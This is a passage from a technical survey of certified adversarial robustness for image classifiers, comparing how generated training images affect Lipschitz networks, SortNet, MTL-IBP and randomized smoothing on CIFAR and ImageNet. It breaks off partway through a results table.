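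Longer training helped little without generated images. On real images alone, LOT-L lost 0.14 points between 200 and 600 epochs, and GloroNet-L gained 0.12 points between 800 and 2,400. With generated images, the same extensions added 1.47 and 1.06 points to their best results. Adding generated images but keeping the original training schedule would therefore miss roughly a third of the available gain on both networks.

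With generated images, LOT-L's clean accuracy at 600 epochs rose from 76.62% to 81.42%, about as much as its certified accuracy. GloroNet-L's clean accuracy at 2,400 epochs rose only from 79.33% to 80.28%, while its certified accuracy rose by 2.91 points. GloroNet-L led in certified accuracy by 0.8 points on real images, but LOT-L led by 0.9 points when generated images were used. With one run each, this is weak evidence that LOT is the better design, but it suggests that a comparison on real images alone may not predict which network benefits most.

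On CIFAR-100, Altstidl and colleagues tested only the largest networks and did not extend the training time further.

| Network | Clean, real only | Clean, with generated | Certified at 36/255, real only | Certified at 36/255, with generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT-L | 46.60% | 50.68% | 32.92% | 36.56% |
| GloroNet-L | 51.57% | 51.71% | 36.41% | 38.90% |

The CIFAR-100 gains of 3.64 and 2.49 points are slightly smaller than those on CIFAR-10 but proportionally larger. LOT-L certified 11% more images than before on CIFAR-100, compared with 7% more on CIFAR-10.

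### Larger networks at three radii

The networks with the highest certified accuracies come from a line of work that began with LiResNet, which *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* introduced in 2023. Each of its blocks computes x + conv(x), where conv is a convolution. The block has no activation, so the sum is itself a linear map and the penalty can control its Lipschitz constant directly, which makes deep networks practical. With IDDPM images, LiResNet reached a certified accuracy of 70.0% on CIFAR-10 and 41.5% on CIFAR-100 at a radius of 36/255.

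CHORD LiResNet, from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, adds eight Cholesky-orthogonal dense layers of 2,048 units each. The earlier comparison of generators, filters and proportions used this network. At 36/255, the best mixture added 8.9 points on CIFAR-10, to reach 78.1%, and 11.1 points on CIFAR-100. At the two larger radii, it gave 66.6% and 53.5% on CIFAR-10, and 38.5% and 29.0% on CIFAR-100. The improvement over the first LiResNet comes from both the new layers and the better use of generated images.

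Lai and colleagues retrained CHORD LiResNet with and without generated images, which gives a comparison at all three radii, and did the same with BRONet. Hu and colleagues did so with the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt. The table shows accuracy in percent, without and then with generated images, and the gain in percentage points.

| Dataset | Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
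| CIFAR-10 | CHORD LiResNet | 81.0 → 87.0 (+6.0) | 69.8 → 78.1 (+8.3) | 56.3 → 66.1 (+9.8) | 42.9 → 53.1 (+10.2) |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 81.6 → 87.2 (+5.6) | 70.6 → 78.3 (+7.7) | 57.2 → 67.4 (+10.2) | 42.5 → 54.5 (+12.0) |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 85.0 → 88.2 (+3.2) | 73.2 → 79.2 (+6.0) | 58.8 → 68.0 (+9.2) | 43.3 → 54.9 (+11.6) |
| CIFAR-100 | CHORD LiResNet | 53.0 → 61.0 (+8.0) | 40.2 → 48.4 (+8.2) | 28.3 → 36.9 (+8.6) | 19.2 → 26.5 (+7.3) |
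| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 54.3 → 61.6 (+7.3) | 40.2 → 49.1 (+8.9) | 29.1 → 37.7 (+8.6) | 20.3 → 27.2 (+6.9) |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 57.4 → 62.1 (+4.7) | 44.1 → 51.2 (+7.1) | 31.9 → 38.5 (+6.6) | 22.2 → 27.5 (+5.3) |

On CIFAR-10, the gain in points grows with the radius for all three networks. LipNeXt gained 3.2 points of clean accuracy but 11.6 points of certified accuracy at 108/255, so most of the additional certificates at that radius must be for images it could already classify. Generated images raised the share of its correctly classified images that it certified at 108/255 from 51% to 62%. On CIFAR-100, the gain in points is smallest at the largest radius, where far fewer images were certified to begin with. As a proportion of the starting value, the gain grows with the radius on both datasets. For BRONet on CIFAR-100, it is 22% at 36/255 and 34% at 108/255.

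The two BRONet runs share the same architecture, loss function and number of epochs (800), but the comparisons are not exact. In the CIFAR runs with generated images, Lai and colleagues added three generated images to each batch for every real one, so the network processed four times as many images during training. They also switched off weight decay, a mild penalty on large weights. Processing more images is a likely reason why the gains are larger than those of Altstidl and colleagues, who kept the total fixed. The extra computation alone probably does not explain the gains, since longer training on real images barely helped in the earlier experiments. The table is best read as the combined effect of generated images and the additional training that they make worthwhile.

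The size of a gain also depends on who trains the network. For CHORD LiResNet on CIFAR-100 at 36/255, the original figures rise from 39.0% without generated images to 50.1% with them, a gain of 11.1 points. When Lai and colleagues trained the network, it rose from 40.2% to 48.4%, a gain of 8.2 points.

Generated images affect certified accuracy more than the method of Lipschitz control does. Lai and colleagues tried seven kinds of convolutional layer in the same overall network, all with generated images. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% (LOT) to 78.3% (BRO). This range may exaggerate the differences, because memory limits allowed only 2 LOT layers and 6 Cayley layers, compared with 12 BRO layers. The weakest of the seven did better than the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt trained on real images. LipNeXt's lead over CHORD LiResNet shrinks from 3.4 points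 without generated images to 1.1 points with them.

Hu and colleagues also trained a 512-million-parameter LipNeXt with generated images. It reached 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% on CIFAR-10, and 55.2%, 39.2% and 28.3% on CIFAR-100. They reported no CIFAR results for this size without generated images, so the gain from those images is unknown at this size. The model beat the smaller LipNeXt, also trained with generated images, by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 points on CIFAR-100 at 36/255, but by less than a point at the two larger radii.

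The evidence for Tiny-ImageNet is more limited. CHORD LiResNet certified 37.0% of images at 36/255 when its developers trained it with generated images, and 26.2% when Lai and colleagues trained it without them. The 10.8-point gap is large, but some of it may come from other differences in how the two groups trained the network.

### ImageNet

Generated images bring smaller gains on ImageNet, which has more than twenty times as many real training images as CIFAR-10. Lai and colleagues generated two million images with EDM2, a successor to EDM, and trained both CHORD LiResNet and BRONet with equal numbers of real and generated images in each batch.

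| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHORD LiResNet | 98 million | none | 47.3% | 35.3% | 25.1% | 16.9% |
| CHORD LiResNet | 98 million | 2 million | 50.9% | 38.4% | 27.6% | 18.9% |
| BRONet | 86 million | none | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 2 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | none | 55.9% | 40.3% | – | – |
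| LipNeXt | 2 billion | none | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

Both smaller networks gained 3.1 points at 36/255 and 2.0 points at 108/255. This comparison has fewer confounding differences than those on the CIFAR datasets because the batch size was 1,024 with and without generated images, and none of the BRONet runs used weight decay. But if an epoch means one pass through the real images, the runs with generated images still took twice as many training steps, because only half of each batch was real.

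*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* reports 38.3% for CHORD LiResNet on ImageNet with two million generated images, against 35.0% for the original LiResNet without any. These earlier figures are harder to interpret because the 3.3-point difference also includes the effect of the added dense layers.

LipNeXt achieved a similar improvement through size alone. Its two-billion-parameter version, trained without generated images, had half a point higher certified accuracy at 36/255 than BRONet trained with them, but it has about 23 times as many parameters. Its clean accuracy was 4.7 points higher, so it certified a smaller share of the images it classified correctly (72% against 78%). Despite its size, LipNeXt took only 17.8 minutes per epoch on comparable hardware, against 10.5 minutes for BRONet without generated images.

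Larger networks still did better at this scale. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, at the larger radius of 1.0, widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels steadily raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Hu and colleagues did not train LipNeXt on ImageNet with generated images, so it is unknown whether the 3 points that smaller networks gained from such images would add to the gains from size.

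## Training for certificates against small changes to every pixel

Networks built for ℓ2 certificates give little protection against an attacker who moves every pixel value by 8/255, because the ℓ2 length of that change is about twelve times their usual radius of 36/255. Researchers therefore use different networks for ℓ∞ certificates. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, generated images raised the certified accuracy of two such designs, ℓ∞-distance networks and SortNet, by 1.6 to 5.3 points. Certified accuracy fell to zero with a third method, MTL-IBP, but the pattern of the results suggests that the training schedule was at fault rather than the images.

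### Why ordinary layers do badly in ℓ∞

A layer of weighted sums is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ if the absolute weights of each neuron add up to at most 1. No output can then change by more than the largest change in any input. But a neuron with thousands of inputs can give them only tiny weights on average, which makes some simple functions impossible to represent.

One simple task is to detect whether any of d black-or-white pixels is white. An all-black image and an image with one white pixel are 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so a certified radius of 1/2 is possible in principle. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that Lipschitz networks made of weighted sums and ordinary activations, however large, cannot certify a radius above 1/(2d) on a dataset built from this task. For d = 3,072 that is about 0.00016, far below 8/255 ≈ 0.031.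 The theorem sets no limit for CIFAR photographs, which are not such a dataset, but it shows that these layers lack a way to take a maximum.

The MinMax activation common in ℓ2 networks can take the maximum of two values at a time, but Zhang and colleagues showed that a MinMax network must be very deep to represent every function of many binary inputs. On handwritten digits at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, a shallow MinMax network certified only 2.0% of test images, while SortNet certified 93.40%.

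### Distance neurons

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replaced the weighted sum altogether. Each neuron in their network stores a list of values w and computes how far its input x is from that list:

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b,

where b is a learned constant. If w = (0.5, 0.4) and x = (0.2, 0.9), the differences are 0.3 and 0.5, so the neuron outputs 0.5 + b. If an attacker moves each input by at most 0.1, the largest difference stays between 0.4 and 0.6.

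A network whose neurons measure the ℓ∞ distance between their input and a fixed point is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. By the triangle inequality, moving a layer's input x by δ changes its distance from any fixed point by at most ‖δ‖∞, so no neuron's output changes by more than ‖δ‖∞. The ℓ∞ size of the change in the layer's output is the largest of these changes, so it is also at most ‖δ‖∞. The same reasoning applies to every later layer. Neurons that measured ℓ2 distance would not give the same guarantee in the ℓ2 norm, because each of a layer's n neurons could change by the full ‖δ‖₂, and the ℓ2 size of the layer's change could reach √n·‖δ‖₂.

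The last layer has one neuron per class, and each class's score is the negative of its neuron's output, so a smaller distance means a higher score. When input and output changes are both measured in ℓ∞, a margin of M gives a certified radius of M/2, so an image needs a margin of about 0.063 to be certified at radius 8/255.

These networks are hard to train because the output of a distance neuron depends only on the input with the largest difference, so the gradient is zero for all of its other weights. Zhang, Cai and their co-authors instead used smoothed approximations of the gradient. Their best network, which had a small conventional network on top of the distance layers, certified 35.42% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255.

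### SortNet

Each neuron in SortNet, from the 2022 paper, uses all of its inputs rather than only the most extreme one. It adds a learned constant to each input, applies an activation such as the absolute value, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and takes a weighted sum of the sorted list. If every entry of a list changes by at most ε, then the entry at each position in the sorted list also changes by at most ε. Sorting therefore preserves the Lipschitz bound, and so does the weighted sum as long as the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.

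Sorting thousands of values for every neuron would make training very slow. Zhang and colleagues avoid the sorting by choosing fixed weights that let a random maximum stand in for the weighted sum. The k-th largest value gets the weight (1 − ρ)·ρ^(k−1), where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. In training, they discard each value at random with probability ρ and take the maximum of the rest. The k-th largest value is that maximum exactly when it is kept and the k − 1 larger ones are discarded, which happens with probability (1 − ρ)·ρ^(k−1). The random maximum therefore equals the weighted sum on average. With ρ = 0.5 and the values 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, the weighted sum and the average maximum are both 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.025 = 0.575.

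Dropout, a standard method against overfitting, also discards inputs at random, and Altstidl and colleagues call ρ the dropout rate. They used ρ = 0.85 for "SortNet with dropout" and ρ = 0 for "SortNet without dropout". At ρ = 0, all the weight falls on the largest value, and SortNet becomes an ℓ∞-distance network if its activation is the absolute value.

The published SortNet, trained without generated images, certified 40.39% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255. Its accuracy under a 100-step attack was 41.50%, so a better proof method could add at most about one point. Adversarially trained networks reach about 70% under attack at this radius, so most of the gap between them and SortNet must come from the network rather than the proof. One possible reason is that the CIFAR-10 SortNet has six fully connected layers and no convolutions, which would build in the assumption that nearby pixels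 are related.

### Gains with generated images

Altstidl and colleagues trained both designs with the same EDM images as their ℓ2 networks and kept the 70% share of generated images. The table gives the best result for each CIFAR-10 setting from pools of 1, 5 and 10 million images.

| Network | Epochs | Clean, real only | Clean, with generated | Certified, real only | Certified, with generated | Certified gain |
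|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-distance network | 800 | 57.34% | 61.04% | 34.25% | 36.98% | +2.73 |
| ℓ∞-distance network | 1,600 | 57.19% | 62.02% | 34.00% | 37.53% | +3.53 |
| SortNet with dropout | 3,000 | 53.38% | 53.29% | 39.72% | 41.32% | +1.60 |
| SortNet with dropout | 6,000 | 53.36% | 52.41% | 39.05% | 40.70% | +1.65 |
| SortNet without dropout | 3,000 | 56.09% | 54.36% | 37.44% | 41.71% | +4.27 |
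| SortNet without dropout | 6,000 | 54.81% | 54.75% | 36.50% | 41.78% | +5.28 |

Every pool improved results in every setting, for 18 gains in total, though the smallest was only 0.63 points and each setting had a single run. On real images alone, doubling the training time lowered certified accuracy for all three networks. With generated images, doubling it raised certified accuracy by half a point for the ℓ∞-distance network, barely changed it for SortNet without dropout, and lowered it by 0.6 points for SortNet with dropout. Training length therefore mattered less here than for the ℓ2 networks. Altstidl and colleagues did not test larger versions of these networks, because the computation in fully connected layers grows with the square of their width.

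The largest gain in certified accuracy, 5.28 points, was for a network that had lost accuracy when its dropout was removed. Its clean accuracy hardly changed, but the share of its correctly classified images that were certified rose from 67% to 76%. Its final certified accuracy of 41.78% is 1.39 points above that of the published SortNet. The ℓ∞-distance network gained 4.8 points in clean accuracy and 3.5 in certified accuracy.

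Altstidl and colleagues' baseline for the ℓ∞-distance network is low. Zhang and colleagues list one that reached 40.06% on real images alone, thanks to a later training method. This is six points above the baseline and 2.5 points above Altstidl and colleagues' best result with generated images. The 3.53-point gain from generated images comes from a fair comparison of two runs with the same settings, but it does not show that they would add as much to a well-tuned ℓ∞-distance network.

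On CIFAR-100, the two designs had almost the same certified accuracy without generated images and very different gains.

| Network | Clean, real only | Clean, with generated | Certified, real only | Certified, with generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-distance network | 25.99% | 27.73% | 9.36% | 10.47% |
| SortNet without dropout | 24.93% | 27.58% | 9.20% | 17.28% |

SortNet's certified accuracy nearly doubled, and all three pools gave between 16.7% and 17.3%, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. At ρ = 0 the two networks have the same kind of neuron, and on CIFAR-10 they also had the same depth and width, so the difference between gains of 1.1 and 8.1 points probably comes from how they were trained. Altstidl and colleagues did not report results for SortNet with dropout on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, dropout alone gave 2.3 of the 4.3 points that generated images added at 3,000 epochs,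 so some of the 8.1 points might also be available without them.

### Interval bound propagation

The other main way to get ℓ∞ certificates is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes ranges of values through the layers of an ordinary network. It computes the upper end of a weighted sum using the upper end of each input with a positive weight and the lower end of each input with a negative weight. It does the opposite for the lower end. It then applies the ReLU activation to both ends. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible margin over every rival class is positive.

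The example network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, two hidden neurons, and one rival class. The table shows the ranges for two attack sizes. No hidden value falls below zero, so ReLU changes nothing.

| Quantity | Formula | Range at ε = 0.1 | Range at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input x₁ | – | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Input x₂ | – | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.45 |
| Hidden h₁ | x₁ + x₂ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
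| Hidden h₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Margin, by IBP | h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Margin, exact | 2x₂ − 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The proof succeeds at ε = 0.05 but fails at ε = 0.1, even though no attack of that size can change the prediction. A margin of −0.1 would require x₁ to be 0.5 in the first neuron and 0.7 in the second at the same time. IBP does not account for the two neurons sharing the same input, and such errors build up over the layers. But it takes only about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, so it can be used at every training step.

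Training on the IBP range makes the network easy to verify but less accurate. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) compares adversarial training with IBP and three related methods. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, the best of these four methods made up to 25 percentage points more errors than adversarial training on clean images and up to 15 points more under attack. The paper links this to unstable neurons, whose range before the ReLU includes both negative and positive values. The bounds are much looser for these neurons than for neurons that are always on or always off.

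### MTL-IBP

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, combine the two kinds of training. For each image they compute one loss on an attacked copy and another on the worst case that IBP allows, and then minimize

(1 − α) × attack loss + α × IBP loss.

The method is called MTL-IBP, where MTL stands for multi-task learning. The attack may miss the worst change, so its loss is at most the true worst-case loss. IBP may include changes that cannot happen, so its loss is at least the true worst-case loss. In the example above, at ε = 0.1, the best attack leaves a margin of 0.1 and IBP gives a margin of −0.1. The corresponding cross-entropy losses are 0.644 and 0.744. Averaging the two losses, with α = 0.5, gives 0.694.

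The coefficient α sets the balance between adversarial training (α = 0) and pure IBP training (α = 1). De Palma and colleagues chose α = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but only 0.004 at 2/255, where a stronger verifier can make up for loose IBP bounds.

Training raises the radius gradually because IBP ranges can become enormous in an untrained network. For a target radius of 8/255, training lasts 260 epochs. The first epoch uses ordinary training, the next 80 raise the radius from zero to the target, and the rest use the full radius.

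After training, they verify each test image in stages. They first try IBP and CROWN, a tighter method that bounds neurons by linear functions of their inputs. (In the example, CROWN would find that x₁ cancels out and would give the exact margin.) If these fail, they use branch-and-bound, which picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. The neuron is linear in each case, so the bounds are tighter. The procedure keeps splitting until it has proved every case, an attack finds a counterexample, or 30 minutes have passed. An image that runs out of time does not count as certified.

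On CIFAR-10, the stronger verifier helped much more at radius 2/255 than at 8/255. At 8/255, IBP alone certified 34.64% of images, and branch-and-bound raised this to 35.44%. At 2/255, IBP alone certified none, while the full procedure certified 63.24%.

The next table compares certified accuracy for MTL-IBP and the published SortNet, both without generated images.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | SortNet | MTL-IBP |
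|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.39% | 35.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 56.94% | 63.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 18.18% | 26.09% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | 9.54% | 12.13% |

De Palma and colleagues tuned their settings on the same images they used for evaluation, a common practice in this area, so their figures may slightly overstate performance. Even so, MTL-IBP has a clear lead at the smaller radii, and a gain from generated images would be valuable there.

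### The collapse with large pools

Altstidl and colleagues tested MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with pools of 50,000 to 10 million generated images. These are their results at α = 0.5.

| Generated pool | Certified, 260 epochs | Clean, 260 epochs | Certified, 520 epochs | Clean, 520 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.08% | 53.69% | 35.95% | 54.68% |
| 50,000 | 34.14% | 55.46% | 34.74% | 55.64% |
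| 100,000 | 32.04% | 57.70% | 34.57% | 55.88% |
| 200,000 | 21.07%* | 66.04%* | 33.05% | 57.34% |
| 500,000 | 0.34%* | 79.31%* | 17.57%* | 68.63%* |
| 1 million | – | – | 0.54%* | 79.10%* |
| 5 million | 0.00% | 94.60% | 0.00%* | 94.60%* |
| 10 million | 0.00% | 94.82% | 0.00% | 95.09% |

The original table's caption swaps the clean and certified results. They are corrected here because certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, and only the corrected order agrees with the 53.35% clean and 35.44% certified accuracy that De Palma and colleagues report for the same method. An asterisk marks runs whose verification Altstidl and colleagues stopped after 24 hours, so those figures cover only the test images finished by then. Some of the runs would have taken about two weeks to verify. The run with one million images and 260 epochs stopped with a software error.

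The unfinished runs do not explain the collapse. Verification of the runs that scored 0% was often quick because a simple attack had found counterexamples. The networks trained on the largest pools were therefore not robust at all and had the high clean accuracy of an ordinary classifier.

In the MTL-IBP runs with additional generated data, certified accuracy dropped from about 35% to zero while clean accuracy rose by 41 points. This looks as if training had stopped optimizing for robustness. Altstidl and colleagues conclude that MTL-IBP cannot benefit from additional generated data, but if the extra images had simply not helped, certified accuracy should have stayed about the same.

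### A possible fault in the schedule

One explanation, which is a conjecture, is that the training radius never reached its target. Suppose the program measured the 80-epoch increase in passes through the whole dataset, including the generated pool, while each actual epoch still contained only 50,000 images. With a pool of N images, the increase would then take

80 × (50,000 + N) / 50,000

actual epochs. That is 240 epochs for a pool of 100,000, which just fits into a run of 260. For a pool of 200,000 it is 400 epochs, which fits into a run of 520 but not into one of 260. For 10 million it is more than 16,000. The next table compares this prediction with the results of eight runs.

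| Epochs | Generated pool | Share of the increase completed, if the conjecture is right | Certified | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 200,000 | all | 33.05% | 57.34% |
| 260 | 100,000 | all | 32.04% | 57.70% |
| 260 | 200,000 | 65% | 21.07%* | 66.04%* |
| 520 | 500,000 | 59% | 17.57%* | 68.63%* |
| 520 | 1 million | 31% | 0.54%* | 79.10%* |
| 260 | 500,000 | 30% | 0.34%* | 79.31%* |
| 520 | 10 million | 3% | 0.00% | 95.09% |
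| 260 | 5 million | 3% | 0.00% | 94.60% |

The fit is close. Runs with the same predicted share have nearly the same accuracies, even when their pools and lengths are very different. All seven runs at α = 0.5 that would have completed the increase certified at least 32%, and the eight others certified at most about 21%.

Altstidl and colleagues also trained networks at α = 0.05. Without generated images, the smaller α raised clean accuracy from 53.69% to about 65%. With 10 million generated images, it made almost no difference (94.84% against 94.82%). This also suggests that the radius stayed close to zero, because at a radius of zero the attacked copy is the original image and the IBP range is a single point, so both losses equal the ordinary loss and α has no effect.

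If the conjecture is correct, the results don't show whether generated images harm or help MTL-IBP. At 520 epochs, the runs with 50,000 and 100,000 generated images would have spent more than half of their training at the full radius. Their certified accuracy was still 1.2 and 1.4 points lower than that of the run without generated images, while their clean accuracy was about a point higher. These are small differences between single runs, and the pools were at most a tenth the size of the smallest pool in the SortNet table. A fair test would raise the radius over the same number of training steps for every pool and record the radius at the end of each run.

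## Randomized smoothing with generated training images

Randomized smoothing can certify any classifier, because its proof uses only the classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of an image. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues ran the main test of generated images with this method in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021), where they added 10 million DDPM images to CIFAR-10. They certified 66.2% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of about 0.435, compared with 58.6% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 63.8% for one trained with 500,000 extra real images. Other researchers use diffusion models to remove the noise before classification, and the best results from that approach depend on outside data.

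### From a vote to a radius

Randomized smoothing starts from an ordinary network, called the base classifier. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of the input image, runs the base classifier on the noisy copy, and repeats this many times. The smoothed prediction is the class that the base classifier predicts most often.

Let pA be the probability that the base classifier chooses the top class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability that it chooses the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an ℓ2 length below

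R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the smoothed prediction. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.32. If the vote were 99% to 1%, it would be 0.58.

The proof considers the worst base classifier that could have produced the observed vote. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Cohen and colleagues showed that the top class loses the most votes if the base classifier divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share then falls from pA to

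Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a change of length 0.2 lowers the share from 90% to 68% in the worst case, and a change of length 0.32 lowers it to 50%, where another class could tie. The bound is also tight. For any longer change, some base classifier with the same vote would give a different prediction, so nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

The formula is closely related to the margin certificate for Lipschitz-constrained networks. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave a shorter proof in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, which treats Φ⁻¹(p) as the score of a class with vote share p. Each score changes by at most 1/σ per unit of change in the image. An attacker who changes the image by δ can therefore lower the top score by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount, so closing the gap takes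 a change of at least R. Smoothing thus gives a known Lipschitz constant without constraining the base classifier's layers.

### Sampling and its cost

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the certificate uses an estimate. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies to guess the top class. They then classify 100,000 new copies, count the votes for that class, and calculate a lower confidence bound on pA. They set pB to one minus this bound, which simplifies the radius to σ·Φ⁻¹(pA). If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

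If 90,000 of the 100,000 votes go to the top class, the lower bound on pA is about 0.897, and the radius is 0.316 instead of 0.320. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the radius would be about 0.28.

The usual confidence level is 99.9%, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance per image that the procedure returns too large a radius. Over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, that allows up to ten false certificates on average, which is too few to matter when comparing certified accuracies.

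Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. If all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on pA is about 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ, so the largest possible radius at σ = 0.25 is about 0.95. Larger radii require more noise, which makes images harder to recognize. Researchers usually train separate networks at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 and report the best result at each radius, so one row in a table of smoothing results often combines several networks.

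Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on a single graphics card, or about 42 hours for the full test set. An ImageNet image took 110 seconds, so they certified only 500 images, which gives certified accuracy a standard error of up to 2.2 percentage points. Prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 noisy copies of each ImageNet image, it took 0.15 seconds per image, although the classifier abstained on 12% of images.

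More recent work still certifies small samples of images. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 500 ImageNet images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. Its tighter confidence intervals for the competing classes also give larger radii from the same votes.

### Training the base classifier

The certificate is valid for any base classifier, but the radius is large only if the base classifier recognizes noisy images. At σ = 0.25, the noise on a CIFAR image has a typical length of 13.9, more than forty times the radius in the example. Ordinary training does not include such images, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on noisy copies of the training images, with the same σ as in certification.

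Extra images, real or generated, enter at this stage. They get labels and noise just as the original images do, and the certification procedure does not change.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used a different loss, called stability training:

cross-entropy on the clean image + β · KL(prediction on the clean image ‖ prediction on a noisy copy).

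KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of class probabilities is from the first. The first term trains the network to predict the label, and the second penalizes it when noise changes its prediction.

Salman and colleagues combined noise with adversarial training in a method called SmoothAdv. For each training image, they searched for a small change that lowered the correct class's average probability over several noisy copies, and trained on noisy versions of the altered image. On CIFAR-10, their best networks certified 73% of images at radius 0.25 and 38% at radius 1.0, compared with 61% and 22% for Cohen and colleagues' networks.

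A gain at one radius may not hold at another. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) found that the leading training methods consistently beat plain training on noisy images at large radii but did worse at small ones.

### Extra real images

Carmon and colleagues took their extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Most of its pictures belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the researchers trained a classifier with an eleventh class for irrelevant images. They selected 50,000 images for each CIFAR-10 class and excluded any close to a test image. An ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 then labelled these 500,000 images.

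The extra images raised certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.435 from 58.6% to 63.8% and clean accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%. These are medians of three runs, which varied by about half a point in either direction. Two strong augmentation methods, applied to the original images alone, brought essentially no improvement. Mixing in irrelevant images hurt stability training more than adversarial training, but stability training still improved when half of the extra images were irrelevant.

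The extra images mattered more than their labels. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, replacing the true labels of the extra images with a classifier's guesses lowered accuracy by less than one point. This is encouraging for generated images, whose labels nobody has checked.

The extra images don't have to come from the same source as the originals either. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with cheaply collected images from outside the dataset. They also raised it on the house numbers with extra images they had deliberately degraded with noise.

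Salman and colleagues added the 500,000 images from Carmon and colleagues to the training data for SmoothAdv. The table gives their best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at each radius.

| Training data | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
| With 500,000 extra images | 80% | 63% | 52% | 40% | 29% | 19% |
| Gain in points | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

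The gain nearly disappears at large radii, where the networks need heavy noise. Pretraining the network on other data gave almost the same results as adding the unlabelled images (80% at radius 0.25). Doing both reached 81%, so the two kinds of outside data seem to provide much the same benefit.

### Ten million generated images

Sehwag and colleagues replaced the extra real images with images from a DDPM trained only on CIFAR-10. This DDPM generates images without regard to class, so they labelled the images with a classifier that was also trained only on CIFAR-10 and had 99.0% test accuracy. Generating a million images took 23.8 hours on four graphics cards, so 10 million would take about ten days at that rate.

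They trained on a weighted sum of two losses:

γ · (average loss on real images) + (1 − γ) · (average loss on generated images).

For certified robustness, they used the stability loss on each image, with β = 6 and σ = 0.25. They chose γ = 0.4 by trial, which gave the generated images somewhat more influence than the real ones. Each batch contained equal numbers of both, which doubled the training time. If an epoch is one pass through the real images, 200 epochs used 10 million draws of generated images, so each image in the pool was drawn about once.

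The next table compares their results with those of Carmon and colleagues. Both groups used 10,000 noisy copies per image. WRN-28-10 is a wide residual network with 36 million parameters, and ResNet-18 has 11 million.

| Added to CIFAR-10 | Network | Clean | Certified at about 0.435 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | WRN-28-10 | 77.9% | 58.6% |
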